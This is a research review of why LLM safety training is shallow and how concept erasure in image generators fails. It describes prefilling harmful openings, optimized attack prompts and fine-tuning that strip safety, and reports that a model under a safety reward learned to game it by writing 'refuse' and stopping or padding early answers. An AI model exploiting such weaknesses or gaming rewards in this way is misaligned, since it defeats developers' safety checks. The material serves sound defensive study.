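Safety training for chatbots usually combines supervised training on example replies with policy gradients or preference training. Supervised and preference losses contain a term for every token in the reply, and a policy gradient applies the final reward to every sampled token. But *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that the resulting models differ from their untuned base models mainly in the first few tokens of a reply, which it calls shallow safety alignment.

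One study paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers. It gave two versions of the same model each instruction along with a growing part of its answer, and computed the KL divergence between the versions' next-token probabilities at every position. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later. If a model were certain of a token, these divergences would correspond to the base model giving that token a probability of 17% and 61% respectively, so the later difference is not negligible.

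Qi and colleagues then tested how much a refusal opening can reduce harmful replies without safety training. They placed one at the start of the base models' replies and let the models continue. The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
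| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A base model has already learned from ordinary text that apologies and refusals rarely precede detailed help. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its replies begin. The safety-tuned models did rely on standard openings. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Together with the divergence measurements, this is good evidence that safety training used this shortcut, although the opening test alone shows only that the shortcut exists.

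The shortcut fails when something other than the model determines the opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never complied with the harmful instructions when it wrote the whole reply. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42% of its continuations were harmful, and this rose to 57% with 40 tokens.

### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues deepened the change with "safety recovery examples", in which a reply begins with part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions, mixed with ordinary ones to keep the model useful. Half the time the refusal came at the start of the reply, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The loss applied only to the refusal, so the model did not learn to write the harmful part.

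| Test | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized attack text in the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. The model's win rate on an ordinary instruction-following test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement was largest on the test that resembled the training examples. Optimized prompts still worked, but about half as often as before.

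Their other remedy protects the opening during later fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates. They therefore replaced the usual loss with one that multiplies each token's gradient by

$$w_t = 2\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\beta_t\,[\log p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t) - \log p_\theta(y_t)]\big)$$

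The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes a token more probable than it was in the aligned model. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. If a token's log-probability has risen by 2, the weight is 0.04 with $\beta_t = 2$, the value used for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.90 with $\beta_t = 0.1$, the value used after the fifth. For the first token, $\beta_t$ was 0.5.

With this loss, 4.6% of Llama's replies were harmful after training on the same harmful examples, compared with 88.9% after full fine-tuning with the ordinary loss. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. Training on a harmless task, summarizing conversations, raised Llama's rate of harmful replies to 23.4% with the ordinary loss and 3.2% with the constrained one, with almost the same summary quality. The constrained loss reduced performance more in mathematics, where Llama's accuracy was 37.4%, compared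 with 41.7% with the ordinary loss.

This protection leaves the safety behavior as shallow as before. It also works only where a company controls the fine-tuning, since anyone who has the weights can fine-tune with the ordinary loss.

### Why learning concentrates at the start

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the replies that training uses. People who write example refusals do not begin with a harmful answer and then change course. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it seldom produces a harmful opening to practice recovering from.

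In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, based on the size of the gradient. In supervised training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is $p - 1$. If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.2, the derivative is −0.8. Once the refusal has begun, the base model may give the next token a probability of 0.99, and the derivative is only −0.01. The later tokens of the refusal would then contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

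They prove a general version for supervised and preference training. If the base model gives every later token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the derivative of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $C$ bounds the derivative of the logits. They also prove that later positions stay close to the base model throughout training if the updates are small enough in total, though that condition alone would keep the probabilities fairly close to the base model's.

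The measured probabilities are well below what the theorem needs. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then settled at what Lyu and colleagues describe as around 0.5. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the bound holds for every distribution, so it no longer implies a small gradient. Lyu and colleagues consider 0.5 high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible, and treat the measurement as support for a softer version of the theory. This version is plausible for a single token, but a refusal may have only five opening tokens and 300 later ones, so the later gradients could still be large in total.

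Small gradients on a refusal's later tokens also do not fully explain the failures, because these occur partway through harmful answers. The next experiment by Lyu and colleagues addresses this. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data in three ways, then supplied harmful text either at the start of a reply or partway through a refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful continuations.

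| Further training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Within a refusal, 25 tokens | Within a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery after a harmful opening | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recovery at the worst of 32 positions | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable, while training on recovery examples helped greatly. The situations that appear in training therefore matter more than the amount of safety training. Inserting 25 harmful tokens in the middle of a long refusal still redirected most replies. The last method inserts harmful text at 32 random positions in a refusal, finds the position where the model is most likely to continue the harmful answer, and trains it to refuse from there. This method worked best against insertions but no better than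 ordinary recovery training against harmful openings, so each method was strongest on the situation it was trained on.

Bach and colleagues also argue that later tokens receive weaker gradients, but they attribute this to longer chains of dependence. That reasoning fits a recurrent network better than a transformer. During supervised training, earlier tokens are fixed inputs, and the loss at the 300th token reaches the weights through the same number of layers as the loss at the third. A simpler explanation for the large early gradients that Qi and colleagues measured is that the aligned model assigned very low probability to harmful openings, so the loss there was high. Comparing gradients at early and late positions with equal losses would test whether distance also matters.

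### When the outcome is already decided

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives where a policy gradient acts when the goal is to reduce a harm score for the whole reply. Let $t$ count tokens from the start of the reply, and let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given the text up to and including token $t$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

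A position contributes to the gradient only if the token chosen there changes the expected harm. In the three-token example, the first position contributes because "Sorry" leads to safe replies and "Sure" to harmful ones. If every continuation of "Sure" is equally harmful, the positions after it contribute nothing. Young calls the point after which the outcome is fixed the "harm horizon" and proves that the gradient is zero beyond it. Better optimization would not help, because the objective itself gives those positions no signal.

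Real replies do not have such a sharp horizon. Even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's continuations were not harmful, so later tokens still affected the outcome. Young also proves a gradual version, in which the gradient at each position is limited by how much its token reduces uncertainty about harm. The formula averages only over replies that the model itself produces. If the model opens harmfully once in 1,000 replies, anything it could learn about recovering from such openings has a weight of only 1 in 1,000 in that average. This agrees with the explanation based on missing situations.

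The theory also gives a reason for caution about the divergence measurements, because all positions share the same weights and training the opening can change the probabilities of later tokens without making them safer. Young therefore recommends measuring how often a model recovers at each position as well as how far it has moved from its base. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety with automatically checkable rewards, reports high divergence throughout its safety data and low divergence on general data. This shows that the change reaches later tokens and is selective, but a recovery test would be better evidence that the later changes make the replies safer.

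An experiment by Bach and colleagues suggests that the differences beyond the opening carry some information about safety. As the model wrote, they compared its logits with the base model's and lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favored, in proportion to the difference. Harmful continuations after a four-token opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method amplifies the changes made by safety training, so it probably would not work if those changes were unrelated to harm. However, the text directly after a four-token opening is still near the start. The intervention was also very strong, raising the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10. General benchmark scores may not reveal all of its side effects.

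They then trained the model to keep this behavior without the base model running beside it. Training penalized large logits for tokens the base model favored, and the paper reports 48% to 98% fewer successful attacks across Llama and Qwen models. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words rather than harmful terms, so they only roughly indicate where safety training is incomplete.

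Young proposes a more direct objective, which adds a penalty at every position of a harmful answer for failing to begin a refusal. The penalty has strength $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$, where $\gamma$ is at most 1. Beyond the harm horizon, the optimal model raises the log-odds of a refusal by exactly that amount. If the base model would begin a refusal 1% of the time, then with $\mu = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.98$ the optimal probability is 36% at the first position but only 1.7% at the 100th, so even a slow discount makes the protection shallow again. A constant penalty avoids this but moves the model further from its base. Young treats this objective as a theoretical basis for recovery examples, which also train the model to begin refusals partway through harmful answers.

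### How this differs from truncation in image models

Training an image model on its last step and training a language model to refuse both concentrate learning at one end of the chain. In the image model, learning is concentrated at the end because the developer deletes the gradient terms for the early steps. In the language model, it is concentrated in the first tokens. The gradient still includes terms for later tokens, but the model mostly learns from them how to continue a refusal it has already begun.

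The two cases also differ in what the trained steps or tokens control. A last-step gradient omits the steps that determine an image's layout. Safety training concentrates on the tokens that determine whether a reply is a refusal, but does little to train what follows if those tokens go wrong.

Training an image model's late steps also affects the rest of its chain, because the steps share weights. Shared weights help less in text, because a language model's output depends heavily on the text so far. The model can learn to refuse at the start of a reply and still continue a harmful answer already under way.

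A longer backward pass can reach the early steps of image generation, but a language model's loss already covers the whole reply, so the developer has to add the missing situations to the training data or the objective.

### Training only the deciding tokens

Developers can also truncate deliberately in text generation, keeping the start of the reply instead of the end. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. The model is trained to do this with a policy gradient, on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. Each training conversation is known to be harmful or harmless, so a simple rule can check the written decision, and no classifier has to judge the reply.

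The gradient can cover the whole final message or only the tokens up to the decision. Ma and colleagues use the whole message by default. In their comparison, stopping at the decision made the model more robust and left answer quality unchanged, but the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. The gain in robustness is plausible because the reply depends on the decision written before it. When Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be "refuse", every reply was safe, even before training.

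| Model | Safe replies | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% |
| With the new format only | 66.3% | 8.0% |
| With the format and training | 90.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| With the new format only | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| With the format and training | 93.4% | 26.4% |

The share of safe replies is an average over five sets of multi-message attacks. Most of the improvement on Llama came from training, while on Qwen the format alone accounted for about half. The extra refusals are a substantial drawback.

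Training changed the model most during the assessment and around the decision, and its divergence from the untrained version faded afterwards. The method therefore moves the safety behavior from a stock opening to an explicit decision without making the rest of the reply much more independent. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so someone who controls the start of the model's output could still interfere. The tests replayed prepared conversations, and attackers who adapt to the method remain an open problem.

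A rule this simple also allows reward hacking. Without a check that a reply follows the decision, the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. With only a total length limit, it learned to write long answers to the easy early messages until no space remained for the later ones. A separate limit for each message removed that incentive.

### Giving each token its own credit

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback gives each reply a single score, and several methods try to work out which tokens were responsible for it. Some use the reward model's attention weights, some train another network to score individual tokens, and some estimate each token's marginal contribution to the score.

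Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, warn that finer credit is not always better. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal appropriate, which are properties of sentences. Splitting a noisy score for the whole reply among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise. Their method therefore divides the score among sentences first:

1. The software replaces one sentence at a time with alternatives and records how the score and the sentence's vector representation change.
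2. It fits a direction for each sentence that predicts those changes in score.
3. A bargaining formula turns the directions into positive shares, designed so that no important sentence receives too little.
4. A small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

If a sentence receives 0.5 of the score and the network gives its three tokens the values 1, 4 and 3, their credits are 0.06, 0.25 and 0.19. The credits always add up to the original score. Each credit scales the ordinary policy-gradient update for its token, within set limits.

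This method is meant to stabilize training, and there is little reason to expect it to deepen safety behavior by itself. Dividing a refusal's reward more evenly would strengthen the updates on its later sentences, but those sentences follow a refusal, so they would not give the model a harmful answer to recover from. By Young's formula, crediting a token that has no effect on the expected harm also adds no useful signal about safety.

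Training on recovery examples provides the clearest evidence of deeper change. Finer credit assignment could complement this training by identifying the tokens at which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. An experiment could test whether it adds anything by using the same recovery examples with credit assigned to whole replies, sentences or tokens.

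## Testing whether a change in behavior is robust

A chatbot that refuses every harmful request may still continue a harmful answer that someone else has started. Image generators have similar weaknesses, which a developer can look for with six tests. The developer should also run these tests on the original model, because a 5% rate of unsafe pictures is a large improvement if the original rate was 50% but almost none if it was 6%.

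### A scorer that training did not use

The easiest test is to rescore the finished pictures with a model that wasn't used in training. This detects changes that raise only the training scorer's rating. For example, when Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore, the HPSv2 score rose only 23% as much as it did when they trained on HPSv2. For the beach prompt, a developer who trained against a nudity classifier could rescore with a body-part detector built on different data.

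Two nudity scorers can both miss damage elsewhere in a picture. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training only on GenEval's object checker often produced pictures with simplified or missing backgrounds, which the checker does not measure. Clark and colleagues rewarded a model for making pictures that JPEG compresses badly, and after too much of this training it drew an octopus with more than eight arms. At least one extra scorer should therefore measure something the reward does not cover, such as how well the whole picture matches the prompt.

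### New prompts and new noise

Fine-tuning may change a model's behavior on the training prompts but barely affect it on others. Developers can detect this by testing the model on prompts in other styles, provided they report each style separately. When Clark and colleagues trained a model on another dataset's prompts, it achieved 83% of the full improvement overall, but the share ranged from 88% on animation and paintings to 69% on photographs.

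A safety test needs prompts that ask for nudity, prompts that only suggest it, and ordinary ones like the beach prompt. It also needs several starting noises for each prompt. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a supposedly unlearned concept still appeared in nearly 1,000 of 4,000 generated pictures. If a quarter of starting noises bring the concept back for some prompt, a test with one noise will miss the problem 75% of the time, while a test with ten will miss it 6% of the time.

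### Attack prompts

Attack prompts test whether the model can still produce content that ordinary wording no longer brings out. The result depends heavily on the attack. One set of attack prompts succeeded 0.6% of the time against EraseFlow, while a stronger attack succeeded 34% of the time. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) separates static attackers from adaptive ones, who adjust to the defense, and reports that unlearned models remain vulnerable to both. A developer who plans to release the weights should include an attack optimized against the finished model, since anyone with the weights can run one.

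### Fine-tuning on harmless data

People routinely fine-tune image generators on a new style or subject, and may never check whether the safety training still works. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) reported that harmless fine-tuning can bring erased concepts back. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025) found the same after models with erased concepts were fine-tuned on ten concepts in sequence.

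In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD or with SDD, a related method that trains the network to treat an unsafe prompt like an empty one. They then fine-tuned the models on three sets of captioned cartoons, after checking that no picture was explicit. The Pokémon set contains no people, while some of the Danbooru drawings are suggestive. The table shows the percentage of pictures with exposed body parts, averaged over two sets of explicit prompts and two sets of subtler ones.

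| Safety method | What training changed | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD | All weights | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD | LoRA adapters | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| ESD | Separate adapters | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| SDD | All weights | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD | LoRA adapters | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
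| SDD | Separate adapters | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Fine-tuning the original model on the same cartoons slightly lowered its nudity rate, so the cartoons did not simply teach nudity. With ESD and full fine-tuning, the erased model's nudity rate started 45 points below the original's. The gap shrank to 29 points after fine-tuning on Pokémon images, which contain no people, and to 12.5 points after fine-tuning on Danbooru images, some of which are suggestive. Fine-tuning therefore undid about a third of the protection in the first case and almost three quarters in the second. Even on clean prompts, the nudity rate rose from 1% to 9% after fine-tuning on Danbooru.

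During fine-tuning on Pokémon, the nudity came back before the cartoon style appeared. Kim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning first moves the model back toward its original state. To look for signs of this, they subtracted the Pokémon adapter from the original model. Sample pictures then contained less nudity, even though the prompt asked for it, so the adapter had apparently learned to cancel the safety training as well as the style.

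*An Illusion of Unlearning?* gives a compatible explanation, finding that many unlearning methods look successful mainly because a network's last-layer features no longer match the classifier that uses them. Further training could quickly repair this mismatch. The finding applies to image generators only by analogy.

Kim and colleagues' remedy keeps the two changes apart. The developer detaches the safety adapter, trains the new adapter on the original model, and adds both at the end:

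$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{new}}$$

The new adapter then has no safety change to cancel, and nudity stayed at or below 8.5% in all six tests. Like a separate controller, the safety adapter protects a model only if it stays on the company's own servers.

### Which methods held up in SPQR

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of test into a benchmark, *SPQR*, which scores safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness to harmless fine-tuning. They compared 11 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the main test, they fine-tuned each model on about 5,000 captioned everyday photographs. Other tests used captions in four more languages, artwork or medical scans. The table shows robustness for seven of the methods, where higher is better. The last column uses attack prompts from Ring-a-Bell instead of the ordinary harmful prompts.

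| Method | All weights | Cross-attention only | LoRA | All weights, other languages | All weights, attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| SalUn | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ESD | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| MACE | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
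| Forget-Me-Not | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

RECE and the formula-based method it extends, Unified Concept Editing, held up best when fine-tuning on English captions changed all the weights. AdvUnlearn did badly throughout, although it had resisted attack prompts well in Kusumba and colleagues' tests, which involved no later fine-tuning. A method that resists attacks may therefore not resist fine-tuning. ESD's fall from 0.68 to 0.02 is a reason to repeat the attack test after fine-tuning too.

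The ranking is more useful than the scores themselves. Alam and colleagues define robustness as

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning, so a model that did not change would score 0.5. SalUn produced only 0.2% harmful pictures before fine-tuning. Its rate could not fall by more than that, which limits its score under this formula to 0.55, yet its reported scores go up to 1.00. The published numbers must come from a different calculation.

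The score also measures change, so a method that removes little can get a good score. In Grebe and colleagues' test on FLUX, Unified Concept Editing left 73 of 100 basic nudity prompts unsafe. A developer should report both the change and the unsafe rate after fine-tuning.

For most methods, LoRA fine-tuning did less harm than changing all the weights, but the LoRA runs lasted 1 to 3 epochs and the full runs 10 to 20. Adapter size also mattered, since raising the rank from 4 to 16 lowered Unified Concept Editing's score from 0.92 to 0.67. How the safety training was stored may matter too. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, a LoRA adapter trained on top of a fully fine-tuned ESD model left the rate of unsafe pictures at about 9%, but when both changes were adapters, the rate rose from 4% to 20%.

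Newer models showed the same order, with 0.91 for Unified Concept Editing and 0.68 for ESD on FLUX. Repeating the safety training after fine-tuning recovered 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for Forget-Me-Not.

### A later test and a possible defense

In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) tracked when an erased concept returned. They fine-tuned each model in ten stages, starting with the concepts most similar to the erased one.

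| Method | Van Gogh's style | Golf balls |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, outside cross-attention | Returned at stage 6 | Returned at stage 1 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | Did not return | Returned at stage 4 |
| Unified Concept Editing | Did not return | Erasure failed at the start |
| Receler | Did not return | Did not return |

The two versions of ESD use the same loss but change different weights, so the choice of weights affects how long an erasure lasts. The first stages used objects closely related to golf balls, which makes the early return of golf balls less alarming.

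Their defense adds 100 training steps after the erasure. It first records how the network responds to things that look like the erased object, such as eggs and marbles for golf balls. It then removes the parts of each training gradient that lie along the main directions of those responses. Van Gogh's style no longer returned in the weaker ESD model, and golf balls returned at stage 4 instead of stage 1. However, a classifier still recognized Van Gogh's style in 28.6% of pictures, just below the 30% threshold, and the percentages suggest only about 20 pictures per stage. The defense changes the gradients only during the extra 100 steps, so a comparison with 100 extra steps of ordinary erasure would show whether that change is responsible for the improvement.

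A fine-tuning test of the beach model could use one dataset without people and one with clothed people, and train both a LoRA adapter and the full weights. The developer should measure nudity from the first few hundred steps onward and fine-tune the original model on the same data for comparison. Almost all the safety-trained models in these studies came from erasure methods. The exception was the original FLUX.1-dev, which Kim and colleagues treat as safety-aligned although its developer has not disclosed how it was trained. It produced more nudity after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on the Pokémon set, and after 2,000 steps signatures appeared in 25% of its pictures instead of 3%. It is still unknown how well safety training through reward gradients would withstand fine-tuning.

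### Variety and quality on unrelated prompts

A model can also pass the earlier tests because training damaged it. In *SPQR*, the erasure method EraseDiff scored 0.988 for safety but 0.593 for prompt adherence and 0.050 for quality, close to the bottom of the scale. Testing the model on ordinary prompts unrelated to the safety objective reveals this kind of damage, and generating many pictures from one prompt shows whether its outputs have become less varied.

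Good image quality is no evidence that safety survived fine-tuning. After harmless fine-tuning, AdvUnlearn's images became much more realistic (its FID fell by 57 points), but its robustness was among the worst. A company that monitored only quality would have missed the safety problem.

### Human judgment

People can catch errors that all the automatic scorers share, such as when classifiers and human viewers assigned different genders to the same portraits. To check their detectors, Alam and colleagues had three people label 250 pictures. The detectors flagged 10% of the safe pictures and missed 11% of the unsafe ones overall and 17% of the violent ones.

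These error rates do not apply to other pictures. If the detectors flagged 10% of all safe pictures, no model could score much below 10% unsafe, yet SalUn scored 0.2%. A developer should therefore have people label a sample from each test, with pictures from the original and trained models mixed in random order. The labelers should record whether each picture contains nudity and, separately, whether it still shows what the prompt asked for. The sample has to be fairly large, because finding no unsafe pictures among 300 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

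### Cat textures on a mouse

Clark and colleagues prompted a generator for pictures of a mouse, a bear or a dog, and rewarded it when ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labeled a picture "cat". The mice took on cat-like textures but mostly kept their shapes, so this is a clear example of a change that would fail the human test. Clark and colleagues wanted to expose the classifier's biases, and they attribute the result to its known reliance on texture.

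The length of the backward pass could also have contributed. Late steps determine fine detail, so a gradient from the last step can change fur more directly than body shape. But their description of the experiment doesn't give a value for $K$ or compare backward passes of different lengths. The prompt also still specified a mouse, which may have helped preserve the shape.

The evidence better supports the scorer as the cause. Every term in the gradient sum contains the classifier's gradient, so a longer backward pass only applies the classifier's bias toward texture at more steps. In Shen and colleagues' portrait training, gradients reached every sampling step, and the model still produced faces that fooled a classifier. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* provides further evidence. Its runs with and without a KL penalty showed similar reward hacking once they reached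 similar rewards, so the penalty mostly delayed the problem.

However, the scorer is probably not the only cause. Yan and colleagues blame reward hacking on applying a single final reward equally to every step. Their method kept more variety than DDPO at nearly the same aesthetic score, so the training method can matter even when the scorer stays the same. *ReDiF* (2025) suggests that the type of gradient matters too. Direct backpropagation follows the scorer's gradient exactly, including directions that raise the score without improving the picture. A policy gradient follows that gradient only on average, without computing it, but can still exploit the reward.

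### Studies that come close to isolating depth

No published study appears to hold the safety objective, the model and the compute fixed while varying only how far the gradient reaches. Several come close:

- Clark and colleagues varied $K$ from 1 to 50, but on aesthetic and preference scores, and with equal numbers of updates instead of equal compute.
- *Diffusion-DRF* varied $K$ from 1 to 4 on a video model. It did not test safety, and it makes no claim that its truncated gradient is equivalent to the full one.
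- Wu and colleagues gave each method the same two hours to remove books from pictures. The methods differed in several ways besides depth, and only the training detector judged the results.
- *ReDiF* compared a policy gradient with direct backpropagation at the same reward, starting model and budget. The direct version also used a truncated backward pass and a sampler without fresh noise.

### A controlled comparison

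A suitable experiment would train LoRA adapters of the same size on one 50-step model, with a reward that combines a low nudity score with a good match to the prompt. The three main arms would each train five steps per update and block the gradient between steps, so each would use about 65 units of compute per picture.

| Arm | Steps trained in each update |
|---|---|
| Late | The last five |
| Half | Five drawn at random from the last 25 |
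| Whole | Five drawn at random from all 50 |

*Reward Score Matching* shows that existing methods differ both in which steps they train and in how strongly they train each one. To keep differences in strength from distorting the comparison, every arm should weight its steps by the same rule, scale its updates to the same length and get the same number of learning-rate trials. A fourth arm could test whether interactions between steps matter by using the exact gradient through the whole chain, with clipping and about a third as many pictures.

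The three main arms should each run with two scorers, one a single nudity classifier and the other an average of several classifiers with different designs and training data. Five runs of each combination would make 30 runs. With 1,000 test pictures and an unsafe rate of 10%, sampling alone gives the measured rate a standard error of about one percentage point, and differences between runs will probably add more.

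An arm that learns faster may also exploit the scorer sooner, so the main comparison should use the first checkpoint in each run that reaches the same training reward. A second comparison at equal compute would show which arm reaches that reward with the least compute. The researchers then run all six tests on the selected checkpoints. Before training starts, they should name three main outcomes: nudity on new prompts as judged by people, the success rate of an attack optimized against each model, and the rise in nudity after harmless fine-tuning.

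| Result at equal training reward | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|
| Unsafe rates fall as the reach grows, with both scorers | Gradient depth |
| Reach makes no difference, but the combined scorer does better | The scorer |
| A longer reach helps only with the combined scorer | Both |
| The late arm does as well as the others or better | Truncation is enough for this objective |

How far back the gradient reaches seems most likely to matter on new prompts, because the early steps largely settle a picture's content. There is less reason to expect a longer reach to help against later fine-tuning. In experiments by Aladawi and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, how long an erasure lasted depended on which weights stored it and whether later training could cancel it.
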